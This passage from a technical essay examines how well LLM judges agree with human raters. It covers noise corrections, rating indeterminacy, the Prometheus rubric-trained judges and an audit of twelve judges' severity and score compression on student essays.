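The fairer benchmark shrinks the judge's lead in the managerial study, but in other studies it can reverse the conclusion. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), people worked with chatbots to reproduce an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. GPT-5 scored the results, and three human raters scored 54 submissions per task with the same rubrics. The average correlation across tasks was 0.298 between two human raters and 0.301 between the judge and the humans' average. Morabito and colleagues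 take this to mean that the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

The third and fifth columns below are estimates from the two formulas.

| Task | Two raters | One rater with the average of the other two | Judge with the average of all three | Judge, corrected for human noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.387 | 0.46 | 0.575 | 0.71 |
| Message | 0.280 | 0.35 | 0.171 | 0.23 |
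| Acronyms | 0.226 | 0.29 | 0.156 | 0.23 |

The judge agrees with the average rating more than a typical rater does on images, but less on the other two tasks, even though it is compared with an average of three raters, which is slightly less noisy than the average of two used for each rater. Morabito and colleagues attribute the low correlations to the subjectivity of the tasks rather than to the judge. Subjectivity explains some of the drop, but correcting for the raters' disagreement only raises the judge's correlation to 0.23. On the image task, the judge agrees with raters more than they agree with one another, which Morabito and colleagues argue can't reasonably be expected of a judge. This is possible because the ceiling in the attenuation formula is the square root of the reliability, which is higher than the reliability itself unless that is 0 or 1.

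With 54 submissions, the confidence interval around 0.171 runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.4, so the judge may be no worse than a person at rating messages. The judge's prompt also included the job description that each message answered, while the human raters saw only the message.

### Comparing one rater with one rater

Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, avoid the mismatch by comparing judges with individuals. Three trained annotators and 54 models scored 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 by checking them against a reference answer. The average kappa between two annotators was 0.801. For each model, Han and colleagues average its kappa with each of the three annotators, then calculate

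$$z = \frac{\kappa_{\text{judge}}-\mu_{\text{human}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between the human pairs. They call a judge "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1 and "super-consistent" if z is above 1. Among the 36 judges that also had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, 23 were human-like and 4 super-consistent.

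The one-to-one comparison is sound, but the cut-offs are unreliable. With three annotators there are only three pairs, so σ is the standard deviation of three numbers. The published z-scores imply a σ of about 0.02 and a human mean near 0.78 instead of 0.801. One model with a kappa of 0.804 counts as super-consistent, while GPT-4.5, with a slightly higher kappa of 0.806, counts as human-like. It seems safer to conclude that many judges agreed with an annotator on this task about as closely as another annotator did.

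A judge can also agree with people more than they agree with each other. This happens whenever the judge is closer than a typical person to the opinion people share. Han and colleagues note that it could mean either greater reliability or oversimplified judgments.

The annotators probably agreed so closely in large part because they had a reference answer, chose from only three scores, and had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot before they could start. The managers, by contrast, had to decide how far they agreed with a business recommendation.

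A range of judge–human correlations is hard to interpret by itself because each correlation depends on the reliability of the human ratings as well as the quality of the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* covers 13 studies in which the judge's correlation with experts ran from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. Setting aside sampling error, a correlation of 0.94 requires human ratings with a reliability of at least 0.94² ≈ 0.88. A correlation of 0.40 could come from a poor judge or from unreliable human ratings. The low values were concentrated in areas such as open-ended counseling, where experts might well disagree. The review also describes a judge that matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority of experts only 51% of the time. Matching at least one expert is an easy standard, and it gets easier with every expert added.

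### Random error and real disagreement

The formulas treat every difference between raters as noise. Some differences are noise, as when a tired rater misreads an answer, or wavers between a 3 and a 4 and would choose differently tomorrow. But raters can also consistently disagree about what the rubric means. If one teacher thinks "a minor gap" covers the missing 400-year rule in the leap-year answer and a colleague doesn't, the first will give the answer a 4 every time and the second a 3.

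Asking people to score the same responses twice can help separate inconsistency from real differences of opinion. Suppose two raters' scores correlate at 0.3. If each rater's scores correlate at 0.35 with their own earlier scores, the attenuation formula gives a correlation of 0.3/0.35 = 0.86 between their underlying opinions, so the low agreement comes mostly from inconsistency. If each rater's scores correlate at 0.8 with their earlier ones, the result is 0.3/0.8 = 0.38, so their opinions really do differ. The managers rated each recommendation only once, so their agreement figure of 0.158 can't be broken down this way.

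*Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes people's random errors, which change when someone repeats the rating, from a model's errors, which tend to recur. In one of its tests, on whether one sentence follows from another, repeated runs of Claude 3 Sonnet agreed at a Krippendorff's α of 0.96, compared with 0.70 between people. Averaging more runs of such a judge would hardly help, because the runs would repeat the same mistakes.

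They then sorted the items by how much five human raters agreed. Over all items, the judge's majority answer agreed with the human majority at 0.72, slightly better than people agreed with each other. The sorted results looked different:

| Items | Between people | Judge's majority with human majority |
|---|---|---|
| All five people agree (58%) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree (25%) | 0.39 | 0.66 |
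| Fewer agree (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Elangovan and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent agreement between AI judges and the human majority comes from noisy labels. Their simulation with random labels shows how this happens. When two people disagree on a yes/no question, even a coin flip will always match one of them.

The difference between the columns exaggerates how far the judge falls short of human raters. People agree perfectly in the top row because the researchers selected the items on which all five agreed, and a sixth person would not match them every time. The judge still contradicted the unanimous panel on 11% of those items. These cases are the most worth reading, since random error in the human ratings is unlikely to explain them.

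On a 1–5 scale, a judge can even agree least with people on the items they score unanimously. Elangovan and colleagues also had Mistral Large 2 rate the coherence of 1,600 summaries that three experts had each scored. Its α with the experts' median was 0.55 where the experts were most divided and 0.35 where they were unanimous, though its Spearman correlation was slightly higher in the unanimous group. A likely explanation is that the experts agreed most at the ends of the scale, which the judge rarely used. It gave no 1s and hardly any 5s, while the experts' median was 5 for over 24% of the summaries.

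The choice of reference could also change which judge looked best. For the relevance of summaries on which experts were divided, Mistral's ratings correlated better than Claude 3 Sonnet's with the experts' median (Spearman 0.42 vs. 0.36), but worse with a single expert's ratings (0.19 vs. 0.22). These models are long out of date, but the measured agreement of newer judges still depends on the reference.

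### When one rater would accept two scores

Even a single careful rater may find more than one score reasonable. The teacher who gave the leap-year answer a 3 might also have accepted a 4. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They attribute it to missing context and to incomplete definitions of the quality being rated, such as "helpful" or "toxic".

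Most studies use forced choice, in which the rater has to pick one option. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters for a response set, which includes every option they consider reasonable. Forced choice loses information that no later analysis can recover. For example, two comments can produce identical forced-choice data, with half of a panel labeling each one toxic, for different reasons. On the first, half the panel might be sure that the comment is toxic and the other half sure that it isn't. On the second, everyone might think both answers are defensible and pick one at random.

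This can also make a judge and a person appear to disagree when they don't. If both would accept a 3 or a 4, but the person chooses the lower score when unsure and the judge chooses the higher, their exact agreement on those responses is 0%. A judge and a person can also appear to agree when they don't, if the judge gives the same score as the person but would have rejected the other scores that person accepted.

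Across 11 rating tasks and nine models, Guerdan and colleagues found that choosing a judge by forced-choice agreement could yield one that performed up to 31% worse than the judge chosen with response sets. This figure treats agreement with response sets as the correct standard. The rationale for that standard is that the person using the judge should decide how to handle doubtful cases. A content moderator, for example, might want to remove anything that could reasonably be read as toxic, whatever raters chose when forced to pick one answer.

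Response sets take raters more work, especially on a 1–5 scale, which has 31 possible sets. Clearer instructions are an easier remedy, since Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choice loses nothing if the instructions settle every doubtful case. For yes/no ratings, they suggest adding a "maybe" option for cases where both answers are reasonable. On a 1–5 scale, a rule such as "if torn between two scores, give the lower" would at least make people and the judge resolve doubts in the same direction.

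### Whether to average divided raters

If raters differ only through random error, their average score is the best target available, but if they want different things, the average may not reflect any rater's view. Suppose half of a panel gives a blunt answer a 5 because it is honest, and the other half gives it a 1 because it is rude. A judge that gives it a 3 matches the average but is two points away from every rater.

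A larger panel doesn't solve this. With enough raters, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability close to 1 for any positive correlation between them. High reliability means that another panel from the same population would produce nearly the same average, but both panels could still contain a lasting split. The managers' estimated reliability of 0.75 could reflect a common view obscured by noise or a fairly stable average of different views.

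Elangovan and colleagues propose a measure that keeps the spread. It groups responses by their median human score, compares the distribution of human scores in each group with the distribution of the judge's scores, and averages the differences:

$$JS_b = \sum_r \frac{n_r}{n}\,JS\!\left(P_r^{\text{human}},\,P_r^{\text{judge}}\right)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no scores in common. A judge can do well on this measure by giving each score about as often as people do, even if it gives those scores to the wrong responses, so Elangovan and colleagues recommend it as a supplement to correlations. Guerdan and colleagues object that it still relies on forced-choice ratings.

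The right target depends on what the score is for. A company that wants to predict average user satisfaction should use the raters' average score, provided the raters resemble its users. For policy compliance, a ruling from the policy's author should override a majority of raters who misread it. In a safety check, one rater who notices a dangerous dose in a medical answer should outweigh four who miss it, but in an average the four would outweigh the one.

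## Judges trained on rubrics: the Prometheus models

A rubric can tell a judge what to look for, if the judge can follow it. In 2023, GPT-4 followed custom rubrics much better than any open model (one that anyone can download and run). But OpenAI could change GPT-4 at any time, and using it as a judge was expensive. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Prometheus* that scoring four kinds of model in four sizes on 1,000 prompts could cost over $2,000. They trained an open judge to replace it, and developers have since trained several other open judges on the same data.

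Prometheus is Meta's Llama 2 chat model, trained further on examples of scoring. It receives an instruction, a response, a rubric describing each score from 1 to 5, and a reference answer that would earn a 5. It writes feedback and then gives a whole-number score.

*Atla Selene Mini* (2025), a report on a later judge, reprints one of the training examples. A novelist asks for a funny author's note for a comic mystery, and the rubric runs from 1 ("devoid of any humor or wit") to 5 (perfectly integrated humor). The response gets a 1. It includes the line "I also experienced a light-hearted anecdote during the writing process" but doesn't tell the anecdote.

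### How GPT-4 wrote the training data

Kim and colleagues built the training set, called the Feedback Collection, in four steps:

1. The researchers wrote 50 rubrics by hand.
2. GPT-4 expanded these to 1,000, working from four randomly chosen examples at a time.
3. GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions for each rubric, or 20,000 in all, each with a reference answer.
4. GPT-4 wrote five more responses to each instruction, one for each score from 1 to 5, with feedback explaining the score. This produced 100,000 responses.

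In the last step, GPT-4 received the score before it wrote the response. A 2 in this data set therefore means that GPT-4 tried to write a response worth a 2, not that it read a response and judged it to be a 2. When Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 score test responses made in the same way, its scores correlated with the intended ones at only about 0.74.

The data contain 20,000 responses at each score. If most training examples were 5s, a model could do well by giving a 5 whenever it was unsure. With equal numbers, the same guess is right only 20% of the time, so the model has to learn from the text. The researchers also told GPT-4 to match the length of the reference answer at every score, so that Prometheus would not learn to reward length.

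Balanced training data may prepare a judge poorly for settings where most responses are good, since three-fifths of the training responses deserved a 3 or less. When human raters preferred GPT-4's feedback to Prometheus's, their main complaint was that Prometheus was too critical. Kim and colleagues suggest that this comes from training a model only to evaluate, but the mix of scores may have contributed.

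### The correlation of 0.897

In the best-known result for Prometheus, the 13-billion-parameter version reached a Pearson correlation of 0.897 with human scores on 45 responses, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5. Nine crowdworkers supplied the human scores, and each response had its own rubric. Some of the responses came from Feedback Bench, a test set that GPT-4 wrote in the same way as the training data but with new rubrics. The rest came from Vicuna Bench and MT Bench, two sets of chatbot prompts for which the Prometheus team wrote rubrics.

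The standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.82 to 0.94 for Prometheus and 0.79 to 0.93 for GPT-4. The study therefore can't show which of the two was better, but both were clearly better than GPT-3.5, whose interval is about 0.11 to 0.61.

The crowdworkers also compared two judges' feedback on each response. They were told to score the response first, but if the feedback was already on the screen, it may have pulled their scores toward the judges'. They preferred Prometheus's feedback to GPT-4's 59% of the time, but this is weak evidence that Prometheus's feedback was accurate. In one example, a man stands facing a pole just after sunrise and its shadow falls to his right, so he is facing south. A chatbot answered east. GPT-4's feedback gave the correct direction and Prometheus's said west, yet the raters faulted GPT-4's for being too abstract.

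The test also left out coding and mathematics, where Kim and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 was hard to beat. They show Prometheus grading a C++ program that should count how often one word appears in a file. The program overwrites the target word with each word it reads, so it counts every word. GPT-4 identified this error and gave the program a 3, while Prometheus called it correct and gave it a 5.

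### The same judge on FLASK

In *Prometheus 2* (2024), Kim, Suk and colleagues tested the original model and two successors on FLASK, a benchmark from the 2023 paper of the same name by Ye, Kim and colleagues. FLASK divides quality into 12 skills, such as factuality, conciseness and logical correctness, and has a five-level rubric for each. Evaluators score a response only on the skills that matter most for its instruction. Ten people scored four chatbots' responses to 200 instructions.

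| Judge | Pearson with people, 45 responses | Pearson with people, FLASK |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.882 | 0.679 |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | 0.573 |
| Prometheus 2 (8x7B) | – | 0.555 |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | – | 0.545 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.392 | 0.450 |
| Prometheus (13B) | 0.897 | 0.449 |

Prometheus was level with GPT-4 on the 45 responses but only with GPT-3.5 on FLASK, though the two tests used different versions of GPT-4. Chance can't explain the drop. Even if FLASK's roughly 2,000 human scores carried only as much information as 200 independent ones, the interval around 0.449 would be about 0.33 to 0.55, far below the interval for the 45 responses.

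A narrower spread of quality could lower every judge's correlation. If a judge's errors stay the same size while the differences between responses shrink, the errors make up more of the variation in its scores. Statisticians call this restriction of range:

$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

Here r is the correlation in the wider sample, r′ is the correlation in the narrower one, and u is the narrower sample's standard deviation divided by the wider one's. If r is 0.90 and u is 0.40, the correlation drops to 0.36/√0.3196 = 0.64, even though the judge is just as accurate on each response.

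That is a large cut. A test set with equal numbers of each score from 1 to 5 has a standard deviation of 1.41, and 40% of that is 0.57, about the spread when nearly every response earns a 4 or a 5. It isn't clear that FLASK's scores are that narrowly spread. Scores in the larger FLASK data set were heavily skewed toward 5, but Ye and colleagues found that their human raters favored the middle of the scale.

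GPT-4 provides a rough control, since a narrower spread should lower its correlation too. If the narrower spread explained all of GPT-4's fall from 0.882 to 0.679, u would be 0.49. The same u would take Prometheus from 0.897 to 0.71, but its actual correlation on FLASK was 0.449. Noisier human scores or FLASK's more general rubrics should also have lowered both judges' correlations, so something else must have affected Prometheus in particular.

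The most likely cause is unfamiliar material, including the coding and mathematics that the earlier test left out. Kim and colleagues' 2023 experiments support this, since each judge did best on the kind of data it was trained on. The researchers trained another copy of Llama 2 on FLASK data instead of the Feedback Collection. On held-out FLASK instructions, its scores correlated better with GPT-4's than Prometheus's scores did (0.517 vs. 0.467). On new rubrics from Feedback Bench, its correlation was far lower than Prometheus's (0.454 vs. 0.860).

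### Agreement with GPT-4 and agreement with people

Most of the Prometheus results use GPT-4 as the reference instead of people. It is tempting to assume that a judge that agrees with GPT-4 must agree with people, since GPT-4 does. But if a judge correlates with GPT-4 at a, and GPT-4 correlates with people at b, the judge's correlation with people can be anywhere in the range

$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

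On FLASK, Prometheus 2 (8x7B) correlated with people at 0.555 and with GPT-4 at 0.659, while GPT-4 correlated with people at 0.679. Prometheus 2's correlation with people could not have been worked out from the other two figures, which are consistent with anything from −0.1 to almost 1.

The choice of reference can also change which judge looks better. On FLASK, Prometheus (13B) correlated better with GPT-4 than Auto-J, another open judge, did (0.462 vs. 0.430), but worse with people (0.449 vs. 0.473). One possible reason is that a judge trained on GPT-4's writing learns its mistakes along with its good judgments, and copying those mistakes raises the judge's agreement with GPT-4 but not with people.

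On the 45 responses, Prometheus and GPT-4 correlated with the human scores at 0.897 and 0.882, so by the same formula they must have correlated with each other at 0.58 or more. On the full Vicuna Bench and MT Bench, they correlated at only 0.47. This suggests that the 45 responses were easier to agree on than the benchmarks that supplied most of the prompts, perhaps because the sample had no coding or mathematics and included material from Feedback Bench.

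### What the rubric, feedback and reference answer contribute

To find out which parts of the method matter, Kim and colleagues retrained the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus, leaving out one part each time. The first two columns of numbers below come from that experiment and don't use human scores. The last column comes from a similar experiment by Ye and colleagues, who used GPT-4 as the judge, removed parts of its prompt, and compared its scores with people's.

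| | Prometheus, new rubrics (vs. intended scores) | Prometheus, Vicuna Bench (vs. GPT-4) | GPT-4 on FLASK (vs. people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.847 | 0.457 | 0.732 |
| No rubric | 0.745 | 0.355 | 0.696 |
| No written feedback | 0.673 | 0.413 | 0.683 |
| No reference answer | 0.626 | 0.349 | 0.566 |

Removing the reference answer hurts performance most in every column. Kim and colleagues argue that without it, a judge has to solve the problem before it can grade the response. The benefit of having a reference answer may be inflated on Feedback Bench, because GPT-4 wrote both the reference answers and the responses, so similarity to the reference predicts the score unusually well. This problem applies less to FLASK, where the responses came from four chatbots and the reference answers from existing data sets.

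*Prometheus 2* tests how removing the reference answer affects a judge's correlation with human scores. On FLASK, the 8x7B model's correlation fell from 0.555 to 0.411, while GPT-4's fell from 0.679 to 0.616, so the trained judge depended more on the reference. On BiGGen Bench, which has a separate rubric for each task, both correlations fell by about 0.05.

Removing the rubrics that Prometheus had seen in training lowered the correlation only slightly, from 0.860 to 0.837. A reference answer already shows much of what the rubric covers, and the five responses to each instruction differ mainly in the quality that the rubric describes. Ordinary chatbot responses can be good in one way and bad in another, so the judge has to be told which quality to score. Later studies have separately tested the rubric's descriptions of each score level.

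### Merging two judges into one

Prometheus 2 can score single responses and compare pairs. To make the comparison data, Kim and colleagues paired the five responses to each instruction in the Feedback Collection in all ten possible ways, which gave 200,000 pairs in total. The response with the higher intended score counted as the better one, and GPT-4 wrote new feedback comparing the two.

They then trained two copies of the same base model, one to score and one to compare, and merged them. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and the simplest merge takes a weighted average of each one:

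$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{score}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{compare}}$$

The final models use a variant of merging that randomly discards some of the changes that training made to each copy and enlarges the rest before combining the copies. The alternative is joint training, which trains a single model on both kinds of data.

| Training | Scoring, 7B | Scoring, 8x7B | Comparing, 7B | Comparing, 8x7B |
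|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.417 | 0.541 | 64.1% | 74.6% |
| Scoring only | 0.539 | 0.625 | 64.8% | 64.4% |
| Comparing only | – | – | 72.6% | 75.4% |
| Joint | 0.485 | 0.595 | 73.1% | 75.3% |
| Merged | 0.624 | 0.670 | 73.5% | 79.2% |

The scoring columns show the average correlation with GPT-4 on three benchmarks, and the comparison columns show average accuracy against human preferences on three others. (The merged 7B model's FLASK result is higher here than in the paper's main table. The main table's figure would lower its average to 0.61, which is still the best in the column.)

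Training one model on both scoring and comparison produced worse scoring than training on scoring alone, while merging a scoring model with a comparison model produced better scoring. Merging two scoring models trained from different random starts didn't help, so the benefit seems to come from combining the two formats. Merging helped scoring more than comparison, raising the 7B model's scoring correlation by 0.085 but its comparison accuracy by only about one percentage point.

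This experiment compared scores only with GPT-4's, so it does not show whether comparison training brings absolute scores closer to people's. The same version of GPT-4 also wrote the comparison feedback, so some of the improvement could come from imitating it. But joint training used the same feedback and produced poor results, which suggests that imitation is not the full explanation.

Merging also didn't make the two formats equally accurate. When Prometheus 2 (8x7B) scored two MT Bench responses separately, it gave the one that people preferred a higher score 62% of the time. When it compared them directly, it chose the preferred one 72% of the time. GPT-4's figures were 68% and 80%. Tied scores counted as errors, which explains part of the gap between formats for both models.

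### Open judges in 2025 and 2026

Open judges improved quickly after Prometheus 2, but so did general models. *Atla Selene Mini* introduces an 8-billion-parameter judge trained on 577,000 examples from 16 public data sets and compares it with other models on FLASK and BiGGen Bench. Some of the figures come from reports by the other judges' developers.

| Model | Trained as a judge | FLASK | BiGGen Bench |
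|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 0.690 | 0.650 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | no | 0.687 | 0.640 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | yes | 0.660 | 0.650 |
| GPT-4o-mini | no | 0.615 | 0.605 |
| GLIDER 3.8B | yes | 0.615 | 0.604 |
| Selene Mini 8B | yes | 0.613 | 0.584 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | yes | 0.540 | 0.520 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | 0.448 | 0.452 |

Training helps small models a great deal. Training Llama 3.1 8B to make Selene Mini raised its correlation on FLASK from 0.448 to 0.613. But Llama 3.3 70B did better without being trained as a judge, and the 70-billion-parameter SFR-Judge had no clear advantage over Llama 3.3 70B on these two benchmarks.

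A trained judge can also lose most of its advantage when it has no reference answer and only a general rubric. *SPRI* (2025) tested Prometheus 2 (8x7B) this way on BiGGen Bench, using rubrics from MT-Bench and FLASK instead of the benchmark's own. Prometheus's scores had an average correlation of about 0.29 with human scores, barely above the 0.27 or 0.28 of Mixtral, the general model it is based on. Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.42 with one rubric and 0.36 with the other.

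Newer judges need much less data. *R3* (Anugraha, Tang and colleagues, 2025) trained judges on 4,000 or 14,000 examples, some from the Feedback Collection. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote an explanation and a score for each of 20,000 examples, and the researchers discarded those where its score differed from the data set's label. The smaller set also leaves out examples that a small model always got right. The first filter removes bad explanations, but where the labels came from people, it also removes the cases in which people and the model disagreed, from which a judge could learn the most about human scoring.

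Giving a small general model a rubric does not replace training. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B score 300 responses from 0 to 100, using a rubric that described each fifth of the scale. Their scores correlated with the average of nine human raters' scores at 0.275 and 0.340, respectively. Noise in the human scores can't explain these low correlations, because the raters correlated with one another at 0.967. Both models still gave over 90% of responses the same score three times in a row.

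Unfamiliar rubrics remain a problem for the newest of these judges. *RubriX* (Paramasivam and Rajkumar, 2026) describes a judge that converts the response and the description of each score level into lists of numbers, then picks the level whose numbers are most similar to the response's. It writes no feedback. Because it can store and reuse a rubric's numbers, it takes about 28 milliseconds per score even with very long rubrics. About two-thirds of its 34,261 training examples come from the Feedback Collection.

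On new rubrics from the same sources as its training data, RubriX gave the correct score 75.4% of the time, compared with 57.1% for Jev, a commercial judge, and 49.8% for Qwen3-8B, the general model on which RubriX is based. Most of these test labels are again the target scores GPT-4 was given when writing the responses, not human ratings. Across eight human-labeled datasets, Jev was the most accurate on six and RubriX on none.

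RubriX's training helped on some human-labeled tasks. When ranking responses to the same input, RubriX agreed with people more than Qwen3-8B, the model without that training, on news summaries (an average Spearman correlation of 0.483 vs. 0.428) and student essays (0.515 vs. 0.485), but less on BiGGen Bench (0.434 vs. 0.527). Paramasivam and Rajkumar recommend RubriX mainly to users who can train it further on examples scored with their own rubrics. For unfamiliar rubrics, they prefer a general-purpose judge such as Jev.

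## Harsh, lenient and compressed scores, and how to correct them

A judge may use the scale differently from people, whether or not it has been trained to grade. Some of these differences are easy to correct once measured. Other apparent differences in scale use are really disagreements between the judge and the human raters about which responses are good.

### Four patterns

Suppose a person scores eight responses on a scale of 1 to 10 and gives each score from 3 to 10 once. Four invented judges then score the same responses, listed here from worst to best:

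| Rater | Scores | Mean difference | Ratio of standard deviations | Distinct scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | – | – | 8 |
| Harsh judge | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | −2.0 | 1.00 | 8 |
| Judge that bunches near the top | 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10, 10 | +2.0 | 0.49 | 4 |
| Judge that bunches in the middle | 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 | 0.0 | 0.49 | 4 |
| Judge with two favored scores | 4, 4, 4, 4, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 0.0 | 1.09 | 2 |

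The mean difference identifies the harsh judge. The ratio of standard deviations (the judge's divided by the person's) identifies score compression, which is the use of a narrower part of the scale than people use, but only a histogram shows where the scores bunch. The last judge passes the mean and standard deviation checks, and its problem is visible only in the histogram or the count of distinct scores.

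Real judges show all four patterns. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that open models' scores crowded near the top of both 1–5 and 1–10 scales, which produced frequent ties. It suggests that most responses look strong when a judge sees them alone. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) lists coarse bins as one of the measured defects of scoring one response at a time. Judges may also favor some scores because they favor those numbers in general. According to *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026), Asato and colleagues estimated which numbers models favor by asking them for random numbers, then used the results to adjust the models' score probabilities.

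AI judges tend to be lenient in some fields and harsh in others. *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) notes that AI scorers in clinical studies tend to give higher scores than human evaluators. The judge of business recommendations described earlier gave scores about a point lower than the managers did, and most of the essay judges below are also harsh.

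The spread ratio also depends on the human reference. If three raters' scores have pairwise correlations of 0.5, the standard deviation of their average is only 82% of a single rater's, so a compressed judge can look normal compared with that average. Rounding the average can also distort the histogram. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), 4s and 5s made up 25.4% of individual raters' scores but 36.3% of the reference labels. Five of the judges look compressed against either figure, since they gave 4s and 5s to at most 9.3% of essays on any trait.

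### Twelve judges, one set of essays

The best evidence on severity comes from an audit by Sunkavalli, who fixed the hypotheses and analyses before collecting any data. It covers 12 judges from four providers and 2,377 student essays, 977 in Portuguese and 1,400 in English. Each judge scored each essay three times, except for one that became unavailable before the English essays. The whole project took about 110,000 calls and cost roughly $460.

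On the 1,000-point scale for the Portuguese essays, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them, which accounts for the 219-point gap mentioned earlier. The other ten judges also averaged below the human scores. All 12 correlated about equally well with the human scores (0.50 for Llama and 0.53 for Claude), so comparing their correlations would not have revealed the gap.

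The human scores for the Portuguese essays came from practice websites, with one set of scores per essay and no information about who gave them. Whether Sonnet 4.6 was 189 points too harsh therefore depends on how reliable those scores are, but the gap between the judges doesn't depend on them. The human scores for the English essays are more reliable because two trained raters scored each essay. The two raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it. All 11 judges were harsher than the raters on all four sets of English essays, including Llama 3.3 70B, the only lenient judge in Portuguese.

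Severity also depended on the rubric. When the judges gave the Portuguese essays one overall score instead of five separate ones, their severity changed by −0.79 to +0.41 human standard deviations. Rewording the Portuguese rubric mostly preserved the judges' order from harshest to most lenient (a Kendall correlation of 0.89), but rewording the English rubric changed it more (0.56). So a correction measured with one rubric may be wrong for another.

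Nine of the judges were already highly consistent from a single run, so averaging several runs is no remedy for severity.

With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays in the sample passed on the human score but failed on the score from Amazon's Nova Lite. Sunkavalli could not show that severity changes which judge agrees best with people, but the test could only detect fairly large reversals, of about 0.11 or more in weighted kappa.

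The audit also tested for halo, where a general impression of an essay influences the separate scores for grammar, argument and so on. An initial comparison suggested that judges might show more halo than trained people. A second comparison, in which judges and people scored the same essays, found no sign that they do, and Sunkavalli regards the question as open. Asking for each score in a separate call roughly halved the halo.

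### When a new model replaces the judge

Five pairs of judges in the audit were older and newer models from the same company. In the table, a negative change in score means that the newer model was harsher:

| Change of judge | Change in average score (0–1,000) | Change in weighted kappa, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
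| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

If a school switched its grader from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its students' average score would fall by 133 points, or 0.74 human standard deviations, even if their writing stayed the same. The previous Sonnet update raised scores, so schools can't use past updates to predict how the next one will change them.

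Weighted kappa clearly changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that it would stay the same while severity shifted. A change in kappa can therefore indicate that severity has shifted, but it doesn't give the direction or size of the shift, which are needed to correct the scores. A better check is to have both versions score the same small set of essays. With 20 essays, this would detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift would take about 100 essays.

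All the models ran on one hosting service, so changes in the service could have contributed to the shifts. Users of that service would see the same shifts in scores whatever the cause.

### Why strong essays can look underrated

The judges scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays an average of 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth an average of 216 points below it. A judge that used the full scale would have produced much of the same pattern, so these gaps alone don't show severe compression.

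If a straight line is fitted to predict the judge's scores from the human scores, its slope is

$$b = r \times \frac{s_j}{s_h}$$

where r is the Pearson correlation and s_j and s_h are the judge's and the human's standard deviations. With r = 0.5 and equal spreads, the slope is 0.5. An essay that the human puts two standard deviations above average will, on average, be only one standard deviation above the judge's average. The judge gives just as many high scores as the human does, but it gives some of them to other essays.

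Grouping the essays by the judge's scores instead of the human's makes the human appear to underrate strong essays and overrate weak ones. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It happens whenever researchers select a group using one measure and evaluate it using another that is imperfectly correlated with the first.

The human scores in the audit had a standard deviation of about 180 points, and the judges' average correlation with them was about 0.52. In a bell-shaped distribution, the averages of the top and bottom fifths are 2.8 standard deviations apart. If a judge's scores were as spread out as the human scores, its errors on weak and strong essays would therefore differ by (1 − 0.52) × 2.8 × 180 ≈ 240 points. The actual difference was 278 points (62 + 216).

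That average hides real differences between judges, which the published error figures make it possible to estimate. The mean squared error is

$$\text{MSE} = (\bar j-\bar h)^2 + s_h^2 + s_j^2 - 2\,r\,s_h s_j$$

and everything in it except s_j is known. Solving for s_j gives Llama 3.3 70B about the same spread as the human scores and Sonnet 4.6 roughly half of it. So Llama's apparent underrating of strong essays is nearly all regression to the mean, while Sonnet 4.6 really did compress the scale.

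Sunkavalli recognized the problem and ran a better test on the English essays. It groups essays by the first rater's score and compares the judge with the second rater, whose errors had no influence on the grouping. The results were mixed:

- On two of the four sets, all 11 judges showed compression. The median effect was −0.72 points on a set with a 5-point range and −3.28 on one with a 12-point range.
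- On another set, there was no compression.
- On the set of long narratives, the effect reversed, with a median of +2.04 points on a 25-point range.

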